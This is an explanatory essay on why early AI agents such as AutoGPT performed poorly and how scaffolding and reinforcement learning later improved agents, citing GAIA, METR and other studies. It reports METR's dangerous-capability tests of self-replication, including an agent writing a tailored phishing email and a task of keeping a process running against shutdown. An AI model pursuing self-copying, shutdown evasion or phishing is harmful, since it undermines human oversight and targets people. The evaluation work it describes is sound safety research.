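OpenAI charged for text by the token, a unit that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The version of GPT-4 that Xiao considered had a context window of about 8,000 tokens and cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of reply. He assumed that every step filled the window, with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply, and that a small task took 50 steps:

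6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288 per step

50 × $0.288 = $14.40 per task

This estimate is probably too high. The VueGPT reply that Xiao printed is just over 100 words long, so a 1,600-token reply would be unusual, and he gave no data for the figure of 50 steps. But the prompt accounts for two-thirds of the estimate, and prompts were long because each included the rules, the commands and the recent history. Chatterjee's article gave the same prices and number of steps, so it does not provide independent support.

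Xiao's other complaint about the cost was that AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse. A user who paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving recipe, although only the name of the holiday had changed.

These reports are weak evidence about how often AutoGPT failed. People who post online tend to have had either a striking success or an annoying failure, and most were trying a program only days old. Xiao published his article on the blog of Jina AI, a company that sells AI software. The reports do show which failures were common enough for many people to notice, and why so many lost interest. They provide almost no evidence about whether AutoGPT was better than the model it was built around.

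### The GAIA results

The first careful comparison came in November 2023, when *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) introduced 466 questions for AI assistants that most people find simple but tedious. Its co-authors included LeCun and Craig Swift of AutoGPT. One of the easier questions asks how many people were enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote it needed eight minutes to search for the trial, open the right page and find the number, which was 90. A harder question starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. It asks who in the smaller-looking astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that person spent there.

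Every question has one short answer, so a program can mark the responses. The researchers chose answers that did not appear in plain text on the internet, which makes it hard for a model to succeed from memory alone. They sorted the questions into three levels by the steps and tools people needed to answer them. Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten, and Level 3 has no upper limit.

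Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, the newer GPT-4 Turbo, AutoGPT running on GPT-4, and GPT-4 with plugins (ChatGPT add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation). They chose the plugins by hand for each question. The overall scores in the following table weight each level by its number of questions.

| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Overall | Minutes per Level 1 question |
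|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with chosen plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly, and GPT-4 alone answered about 20. Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT's results disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, but their table shows AutoGPT ahead there by about eight questions. AutoGPT lost most of this lead at Level 2, where it got one question right and GPT-4 alone got about six. So the scaffold apparently prevented the model from correctly answering some of the longer questions that it could have answered without any tools. AutoGPT also took slightly longer than a person on the easier questions, while GPT-4 alone took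 about eleven seconds.

The steep drop between levels suggests that AutoGPT's mistakes compounded. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of answering an n-step question correctly is pⁿ, so doubling the number of steps squares the success rate. Level 2 questions take about twice as many steps as Level 1 questions. Squaring the Level 1 score for GPT-4 with plugins gives 0.303² = 9.2%, close to its actual Level 2 score of 9.7%. For AutoGPT, the same calculation gives 0.144² = 2.1%, or about five questions, but it answered only one correctly. The model is crude and the numbers are small, but AutoGPT's result is what one would expect if an early mistake made later mistakes more likely, as in the dental example.

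Tools were sometimes useful to GPT-4. For example, it could not say where a set of Vietnamese moth specimens had ended up without internet access, but it found the answer (Saint Petersburg) in one search once it had a browser. In another trajectory, it searched for the colour of an object in the last scene of the film *Goldfinger*, identified the object as a parachute from a page it read, and searched again for the parachute. GPT-4 could therefore, at least sometimes, use one result to choose a better next step.

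The plugin score also counts against Bengio's explanation that AutoGPT was weak because ChatGPT was not smart enough. GPT-4 answered about 68 questions with plugins and 22 inside AutoGPT, so the model's limits can't explain the whole failure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, likewise found that AutoGPT did worse than a simpler scaffold. The plugin comparison isn't entirely fair, because a person made an important decision for the model by choosing its plugins. Mialon and colleagues call the plugin score an estimate of what GPT-4 might achieve if it could choose plugins well for itself. They also suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were partly to blame, and recommended testing it again.

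Even with a person's help, GPT-4 scored 77 percentage points below people. The human score may be slightly too high, since it comes from the workers who checked the questions and leaves out questions that turned out to be ambiguous, but this hardly matters with such a large gap. A better choice of tools might have tripled AutoGPT's score and still left it failing most tasks that take a person ten minutes.

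GAIA does not test the open-ended goals that users gave AutoGPT, such as running a marketing campaign. Its questions have definite answers and require no action on a website beyond clicking. But a campaign includes many small tasks of the kind GAIA tests, so an agent that fails at GAIA's short questions is unlikely to succeed at the longer goals.

### Why the added parts helped so little

AutoGPT added several things to GPT-4 at once, including tools, memory, planning and self-criticism, so the GAIA scores cannot show which of them helped. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, separated the effects of five similar parts: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning (instructions to set out evidence, gaps and conclusions) and reflection (instructions to assess each result). Each part was a block of prompt text that a scaffold could include or omit, and Liu tested all 32 possible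 scaffolds.

The main test used 100 questions at a time from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Liu scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced, then the score is

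F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

which ranges from 0 to 1. Averaged over ten runs, the scaffold with tools alone scored 0.233 and the one with all five parts scored 0.177. The complete scaffold did worse in eight of the ten runs.

To give each part a single value, Liu used a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let f(S) be the score of a scaffold with the set of parts S. The Shapley value of part i is

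φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (4 − |S|)! / 5!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other four parts. In words, it is the average change in the score when somebody adds part i, taken over all the orders in which they could add the five parts. The values for HotpotQA were:

- tool use: +0.177
- structured reasoning: +0.028
- reflection: +0.004
- memory: −0.016
- planning: −0.029

They add up to 0.164, which, apart from rounding, is the difference between the complete scaffold and no scaffold in the run Liu used for this calculation. Tool use accounts for 70% of the sum of their absolute values. If AutoGPT's parts had similar values, most of its benefit would have come from the tools, which GPT-4 with plugins also had. The features that made AutoGPT look like an autonomous agent would then have added little or done harm.

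The 70% share for tools is misleadingly high, however, because some of it reflects the ability to submit an answer. Liu put the command for submitting in the instructions for tool use, so scaffolds without tools had no proper way to submit, and none of them scored above 0.1. The negative value for planning is also less serious than it looks. When Liu added planning to tools alone, the average score over ten runs fell only from 0.233 to 0.222, which could easily be due to chance. Planning lowered scores mostly when it was combined with other parts.

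This may be because the model could write at most 256 tokens per step and take at most four steps. A prompt that asks for a plan, a list of known facts and an assessment of the last result leaves less room for the action. Liu did not identify a cause. In one experiment, meaningless text of the same length replaced the parts, and scores fell to about 0.03. But scaffolds without tools scored about the same, so the padded prompts may have lacked the command for submitting an answer.

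The best combination also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same small model solved 22% with tools alone, 43% with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all the components. Liu concludes that a developer who added one component at a time would have stopped at tools and missed the best combination. The paper's figures contradict this, because adding only reflection to tools raised the result to 33%, which would have encouraged the developer to continue. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that reflection helps with some tasks and that planning, on average, lowered this model's scores on both tasks.

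The interference was weaker in stronger models. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 in one run, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. That larger model scored 0.369 with tools alone, 0.372 with all five parts and 0.441 with the best combination. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five parts. Liu ran these larger models only once each, so small differences in their scores mean little.

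GPT-4 was probably closer to the larger models in this study than to the small one. If so, interference between parts is unlikely to explain why AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone at Level 2, and the more relevant finding is that four extra parts barely helped Claude Haiku. But Liu did not test AutoGPT, whose memory differed from the "memory" in the experiment, which was only an instruction to the model to keep track of what it had found. AutoGPT retrieved old steps from outside the context window, which is pointless in a four-step task but might be essential over four hundred steps. Planning also helps little when the task is only to look up two facts.

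Another possibility is that no arrangement of these parts would have made GPT-4 a competent agent, because its developers had not trained it to act over many steps. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recalls how the internet "went wild" for BabyAGI and AutoGPT in April 2023, and credits reinforcement learning with making later agentic models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 possible. On that account, the loop in the 2023 programs was roughly right, but the model running in it lacked the necessary training. The GAIA scores are compatible with this, since GPT-4 failed most of the questions in every arrangement that Mialon and colleagues tried, but confirming it would require testing a model that had received such training.

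## METR's tests of GPT-4 as an agent, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which had run GPT-4 in a loop before the model's release. Most tests of language models at the time consisted of short, self-contained questions, and a good score on those is weak evidence of how a model would cope if someone let it act. So METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, with scaffolds that let the models use tools, reason in writing and divide a task into steps. It tested them on the kinds of tasks a system would have to manage to copy itself to new computers and keep running without help, and published the results in December 2023.

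*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password. None managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Other tasks included installing a language model on a rented server and training another model further to enlarge its context window. One agent looked up a person online and wrote a phishing email tailored to them, but made several critical mistakes.

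Setting up a server takes many more steps than searching for a file, so METR's results fit the steep drop in GAIA scores on longer questions. But the results don't show whether the agents fell short because of the scaffold or the models' training.

### One scaffold, three versions of GPT-4

METR's next experiment, published in March 2024, measured the two effects separately. METR first kept the scaffold the same and changed the model. The scaffold, called "basic", was a plain loop with a short prompt that explained the agent's situation and how to write an action. It had two tools, one for running commands on the computer and one for running Python code. METR tested three versions of GPT-4 in it: the base model, the original March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. Because a base model only continues text, METR added an example of an agent at work to that model's prompt.

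METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages:

- "Chat" used OpenAI's own message format and its built-in way of writing tool calls.
- "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and looking at images, along with better prompts and fewer ways for the program to break.
- "All tools + RM" had the model propose eight actions at every step and ran the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the same GPT-4 that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

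The 195 tasks belonged to 12 families. In families with fewer than ten tasks, METR ran each task three times, which gave them more weight.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share of the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and computer systems | 41 | 36% | Repair a faulty server; write a small web service; keep a process running while another program tries to stop it |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2% | Two hacking exercises classed as very easy |
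| AI research | 1 | 1% | Train an image classifier to recognise food |
| Question answering and reasoning | 151 | 61% | GAIA questions; hard science questions with web access; rough numerical estimates without it |

METR let each agent use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably not have raised them.

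With the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded at 5±2% of the tasks and the June version at 30±6%. The most elaborate scaffold raised the June version's score to 38±6%, but METR did not find this improvement statistically significant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. If the two scores for the June version were independent, the uncertainty in the difference between them would be

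√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 percentage points,

so the better scaffold could have made the agent very slightly worse or improved it by about 16 points. For OpenAI's training, the same calculation gives a gain of 25 ± 6.3 points, or roughly 19 to 31. (All the agents attempted the same tasks, so the true ranges may be narrower.) METR's work on the scaffold may well have helped, but even on the most favourable reading it helped less than OpenAI's training did. That training was worth about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT for most users, with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

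### What OpenAI had already trained

METR's base-model agent directly tests the claim by Bengio and colleagues that scaffolding can make a model goal-directed even without post-training. The agent was easy to get running, but it was far from competent, completing about one task in twenty.

A base model will likely have trouble stopping after it writes a command, because documents that contain a command often contain its output too. The model may carry on and invent the output. An agent has to stop, wait for the real result and still follow the original instruction twenty steps later. Training a model to follow instructions helps with all of this, even if the training wasn't designed for agents.

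By June 2023 OpenAI had something close to agents in mind. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that the company had trained the June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a request needed an outside function and to write the call in the correct format. Given "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", for instance, the model would produce a call to an email function with the recipient and message filled in. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Function calling*, described this as in effect the ReAct pattern with models trained to carry it out.

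This complicates Bengio's description of AutoGPT as a wrapper around an oracle. ChatGPT was more than a question-answerer, because OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions and keep to a requested format, and the wrapper relied on both. The base model is much closer to the text predictor in the argument, and adding a wrapper helped it little. OpenAI had already done much of the work for anyone who found it easy to turn ChatGPT into an agent in 2023.

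The timing weakens this point somewhat, because AutoGPT came out in March and its first users had the original release of GPT-4, which could follow instructions but lacked the function-calling training. That training also can't easily explain all of the 25-point rise from 5% to 30%, because METR's basic scaffold used its own plain text format. METR introduced the built-in format only with the "chat" scaffold, so that format's contribution is part of the 8 points METR credited to its own improvements. Broader training in following instructions probably accounts for much of the 25-point rise.

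### How far to trust the numbers

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought it could probably have done better. It also never tested the base model with its best scaffold, so a better scaffold might have gained some of the 25 points. A contributor to the forum thread *Run evals on base models too* expected base models to stay weak at large, open-ended tasks even with substantial prompting, but based this partly on METR's result.

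The choice of tasks probably also exaggerated the differences. METR picked tasks it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for current agents. For some families, it first tried an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent had some success. This removed tasks that every agent would have failed, and it may have favoured models with training like GPT-4 Turbo's over the base model. Question answering also makes up 61% of the score, so the results reflect how well agents look things up and reason about them more than how well they do long jobs on a computer.

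Other limitations suggest METR may have underestimated what people outside OpenAI could achieve. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted examples to imitate but did not allow reinforcement learning. It also did not train the agent on human demonstrations, an obvious thing to try. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR considers much larger improvements likely, especially for someone with access to the model's parameters. A thief who copied the parameters would have that access, which is one reason METR wanted the estimate.

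Commenters on a later forum post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, disputed what these results imply. One wrote that OpenAI's post-training had dwarfed METR's efforts. Another replied that METR doesn't build coding agents for a living and that companies which do might get far more out of a scaffold. The objection is fair, since this was a single experiment by one small organisation, and METR itself compared scaffolds again in 2026 with much stronger models. But METR's four scaffolds roughly followed a year of its own development work, and OpenAI supported the research with computing credits and technical help. If that much effort gained only 8 uncertain points, a hobbyist with a free program could not have expected to do better in 2023.

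### Why AutoGPT did worse than a plain loop

METR also tested two publicly available scaffolds with the same model and tasks: an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and an agent that used LangChain's implementation of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, although AutoGPT had many more features. METR had to modify AutoGPT to run in its test system, which may have hurt AutoGPT's performance.

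The LangChain result is more surprising because its loop was almost the same as METR's. The agent performed very poorly until METR replaced its tools for running commands and Python code with those from the basic scaffold, which cut off long output and stopped commands that ran too long. Without these limits, a single command can print thousands of lines and push the original task out of the context window, or never finish and leave the agent waiting until the run ends. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

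In 2023, a scaffold could make a model perform much worse but, as far as METR could tell, only modestly better. This helps to explain why so many AutoGPT users were disappointed even though the idea behind the program was sound. Much of what they lacked was a few dozen lines of careful, routine code, but even with it they would have scored only about 30% on METR's tasks.

### How the agents failed

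Later in 2024, METR tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, in a similarly simple scaffold on 77 tasks that took people from a few minutes to many hours. The agent did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, though with wide error bars. METR later developed this kind of comparison into the time horizon. Annotators also identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed attempts. The most common was faulty reasoning about what to do next (43 cases), followed by bad plans (25), submitting an answer too early (18), faulty code (15) and misreading a result (12).

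In one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to find the word that produced a given hash, a string of characters computed from the word. It wrote a sensible program to try combinations of letters, ran it once, and submitted "fence", an unsupported guess.

METR judged that 78 of the 152 mistakes, or 51%, would be fairly easy to fix with more training or a better scaffold, without tailoring the fix to the task. It attributed 68 to real limits of the model. To check this, METR took ten failed attempts in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion. It rewound each to the point of the mistake, had the model generate new actions until one avoided that mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten attempts then succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating much the same action, as AutoGPT had.

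A scaffold might be able to make this correction by itself. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, identified all 20 examples of such jumps that METR showed it. But the test included only bad actions, so it couldn't measure whether the model would leave good ones alone, as a useful checker must. METR also said it knew of no fix that someone could write in a few hours and that would substantially improve the agent, even though half the mistakes looked easy to correct one at a time.

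### Compute-equivalent gain

The review by Davidson and colleagues seems to contradict METR. They examined published techniques for improving a model after its initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and further training. They concluded that most of these techniques improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would.

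Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and a technique raises its score to p*. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach p*, the gain is

C′ / C.

The review's main example for agents is LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a scaffold that tries several possible actions at each step, runs its code, and uses the results to choose which attempt to continue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. Matching the scaffold by training alone would therefore have taken more than ten times the compute, so the gain is above 10. However, LATS needed about 80 times as much computation to answer each problem.

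METR's results can be put roughly on the same scale. If the tenfold increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was worth about 25 points on METR's tasks, and every further tenfold increase would add the same again, then 8 points correspond to

10^(8/25) ≈ 2.

The range of 0 to 16 points corresponds to a range from no gain to a gain of just over fourfold. This estimate is crude because the two models differed in more than compute, but it puts METR's scaffold work below most of the techniques in the review.

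Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each side counted. Davidson and colleagues include training such as InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for teaching a model to follow instructions, and credit it with a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other tests. METR also found a large gain from OpenAI's training, about tenfold on the scale above. Only the scaffold results conflict, and the review has little data on scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues note that the ratio is meaningless for most agents because a bare model can't browse the web or run code at all.

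LATS was also measured against a different baseline, a model with no loop, whereas METR measured its improvements against a working agent that already had the two most useful tools. METR could not test LATS because its tasks did not let an agent submit several attempts and learn from the feedback on each, as LATS requires. The review relies on papers whose authors chose their own benchmarks, a bias that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, while METR used tasks that had played no part in developing its agents.

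METR's experiment can't settle how much further training costs. According to the review, such training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the initial training. The review estimates that GPT-4's initial training used about $50 million of compute, so further training would cost under $500,000, excluding the labour of collecting examples and ratings. Even with that labour, it would be cheap for a company that owned a strong model, but an outsider such as METR could train GPT-4 only in the ways that OpenAI's service allowed.

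## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

METR could not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4, but the companies that owned the strongest models could apply it to theirs. By early 2025 they were using it to train models as agents, the second of Bengio's two routes. A precedent was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. WebGPT first learned to imitate people using the browser, and OpenAI then trained it further to give answers that people preferred. The cost of having people compare answers limited the amount of training. Later developers replaced human comparisons with automatic checks wherever they could.

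### One round of training

The developer has to supply a task, an environment in which the model can use tools, and a way to check the outcome. For the campsite task in the AutoGPT example, a developer could build copies of the campsites' websites, so that the correct names and prices never change. The model attempts the task eight times, and the attempts differ because its choice of words is partly random. A program compares each saved file with the correct answers and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for mathematics and code.

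Suppose that two of the eight attempts succeed. A common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so

each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

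The training program then changes the model's parameters so that the words of the two successful attempts become slightly more probable and the words of the six failures slightly less. A success counts for more when successes are rare. Its advantage would have been +2.65 if only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, and +0.38 if seven had.

Most of these methods also limit how far one group of attempts can move the model. If ρ is a word's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises

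min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a word from a successful attempt brings no further benefit once it has become 20% more probable. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The developers of one coding model that Yue and colleagues tested ran 832 such steps on 12,000 programming problems.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from. For a task on which the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

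1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 90% when p is one in four, but only 8% when p is one in a hundred. At AutoGPT's success rate on GAIA's Level 2 questions, about 0.4%, it would be 3% if all the questions were equally hard. So this training needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which may help explain why developers made so little use of it for agents in 2023. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a filter for this purpose. Moonshot first measured how often the model solved each problem, then kept only those of moderate difficulty.

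### Learning from its own mistakes

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation. The developer collects trajectories from an expert (a person or a stronger model) and trains the new model to predict each of the expert's steps. According to *MiroThinker* (2025), a report on an open research agent, no tools run during this stage, because the trajectories already contain the results. The model therefore sees only the situations that the expert's choices led to. Even if the model would have chosen badly at step four, step five in the record follows from the expert's choice.

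The records also have faults. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that trajectories from strong language models often contained malformed tool calls or showed the agent failing to retry after an error. The developers had to filter these out, but removing every mistake would also remove every example of recovering from one. Gwern's essay made much the same point about the records of human experts.

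During reinforcement learning, the model runs into problems through its own actions. In the campsite task, all eight attempts might reach the website that shows no price. Six search for the price again, as AutoGPT did. The other two succeed, one by selecting dates and the other by moving on to another campsite. Training makes both of these responses more likely and the repeated search less likely, although nobody has written a rule about missing prices.

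Recovery matters a great deal in long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at 10% of its steps and recovers from a fraction q of them. Its chance of getting through n steps is

[1 − 0.1(1 − q)]ⁿ.

An agent that makes a mistake on 10% of steps has a 0.5% chance of completing a 50-step task if it never recovers from its mistakes, an 8% chance if it recovers from half of them, and a 61% chance if it recovers from nine out of ten.

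There is some direct evidence that this is what the training improves. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, before and after GRPO training. They used a programming task with tests and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice. A program can score each step in both tasks. They took many points from earlier attempts at the tasks, had each version of the model propose 16 actions at each point, and compared the average quality of the actions. The trained version did better at only 46.8% of the points in the programming task and 42.8% in the game.

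Zhu and colleagues then inserted a wrong action just before the comparison, and the result reversed:

| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Points at which the trained version chose better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Points at which the trained version chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Tasks finished after an error, untrained version | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks finished after an error, trained version | 38.5% | 51.3% |

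During training, the programming agent's reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331, while the average quality of its single steps fell by 0.097. This could happen because only the final outcome earned a reward, so a clumsy step didn't reduce the reward if the agent repaired the damage later. But the agent needs enough steps to make those repairs. When the researchers allowed only a few steps per task, the trained version's lead shrank, and on some tasks it fell behind.

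The training may therefore also help little where a mistake is permanent. In the dental example, an agent trained this way might be just as likely as before to cancel Thursday's appointment too early, and only better at finding a Friday slot afterwards. Zhu and colleagues raise the same worry about financial and database operations. But they worked with small models, and a much larger one may make better single choices as well.

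### Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent inside ChatGPT that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations, in February 2025. It ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the company trained the model with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, its first reasoning model, but on tasks that required a browser and Python. The model learned to plan a search, react to what it found and backtrack when necessary.

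OpenAI's *deep research system card* (2025), a document about the product's risks, adds that the company created new sets of browsing tasks for this training. The model learned even basic skills such as clicking and scrolling this way. Some tasks had a definite answer, while others were open-ended and came with a marking scheme. OpenAI's *deep research* safety page describes the grader as a language model that reasoned before giving a mark, so the automatic check was sometimes another model's judgement.

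On GAIA, a set of tedious questions, Deep Research answered 67.4% correctly with one attempt per question. GPT-4 had answered 4.7% correctly inside AutoGPT and 14.6% with plugins that a person chose. Deep Research scored 74.3% at Level 1, 69.1% at Level 2 and 47.6% at Level 3. If its mistakes had compounded like those of GPT-4 with plugins, its Level 2 score would have been about 0.743² = 55%. The actual score was higher, as one would expect if the agent corrected some of its mistakes.

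But the GAIA results don't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The previous record was already 63.6%, and the system that set it scored almost the same on the first two levels (67.9% and 67.4%). OpenAI also found that many of the answers had leaked onto the internet, and blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

The other headline result came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. Deep Research scored 26.6% and o1 scored 9.1%. In OpenAI's table, only Deep Research is marked as having a browser and Python. It also ran on a newer model. The 17.5-point gain therefore combines the effects of the tools, the newer model and the training.

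A Chinese agent released that June gives a cleaner comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports that one model rose from 8.6% to 26.9% on the same exam, "almost entirely" through reinforcement learning. The agent had a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code, and it averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot generated most of its training questions automatically and designed many of them so that the model could hardly answer without a tool.

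Moonshot rewarded correct final answers, with a small change to discourage wandering. Step i of a successful attempt with T steps earned

r × γ^(T − i),

where r is the reward for the outcome and γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a successful 10-step attempt would earn 0.63, while the first step of a successful 30-step attempt would earn 0.23. The shorter route therefore gets the stronger push.

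These are the company's own figures, and if the starting model scored 8.6% without tools, part of the improvement came from the tools. The agent also relied on Moonshot's scaffold to discard material it no longer needed, which let it continue for more than 50 rounds. Without some way to discard old documents, an agent could overflow its context window within 10 rounds.

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, one of the leaders of Deep Research argued that training a model directly for the desired outcome works much better than combining models not trained for the task. This criticism seems to apply to AutoGPT, though it comes from someone with a product to promote. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) likewise suggests that such training now replaces much of what programmers used to build into scaffolds.

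Training a model to reason does not automatically make it a good agent. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was trained on demonstrations of agents at work. The model wrote so much reasoning before each tool call that it kept reaching its 64,000-token limit before finishing the task. This is one case against the claim on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more like agents.

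### Where the practice tasks come from

OpenAI has not published the tasks it used, but the Kimi K2 report describes how a developer can produce such tasks in bulk. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to create over 20,000 more, in areas from financial trading to robot control. It then generated thousands of agents with different combinations of tools and wrote tasks for each agent, with a rubric for success.

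Language models simulated users who each had their own manner and preferences. Another program simulated the tools, kept track of what the agent had already changed, and varied the results so that some calls failed or only partly worked. A separate language model judged the trajectories and kept the successful ones. This produced tens of thousands of demonstrations, which K2 was trained to imitate before reinforcement learning.

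Moonshot describes the simulator as functionally equivalent to a world model, the component that LeCun says today's agents lack. The developer can then supply a world model from outside during training. But an agent practising on a simulated dental clinic learns how clinics behave in the simulator, which may differ from how real ones do. Moonshot acknowledges this limitation, and it used real environments for programming. It turned changes and bug reports from GitHub into tasks with tests that a program could run, and its system could keep more than 10,000 sandboxes open at once.

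For creative writing and other work without a right answer, K2 compared pairs of its own outputs against a set of rubrics, and these comparisons determined the reward. Moonshot kept updating K2's ability to judge outputs with results from tasks that a program could check, hoping this would also improve its judgement of open-ended work.

Moonshot has since extended the method. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together, and a system that divides a task among several agents working in parallel. *Kimi K3* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot reports that the model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%. These scores show how far an openly released agent model had come by July 2026,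 but not how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from using a much larger model.

### Whether the training adds ability

Bengio wrote as if ChatGPT already had the ability to act and only needed directing. This is roughly right if reinforcement learning only draws out what a base model can already do, although drawing it out takes work. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, ChatGPT lacked part of what an agent needs.

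Yue and colleagues tested this for mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the expected value is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

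For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 60% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. Training made the model favor approaches that often earned a reward and stop using one that occasionally worked.

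Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one outperformed its own base model at every number of attempts, so imitation apparently added something new.

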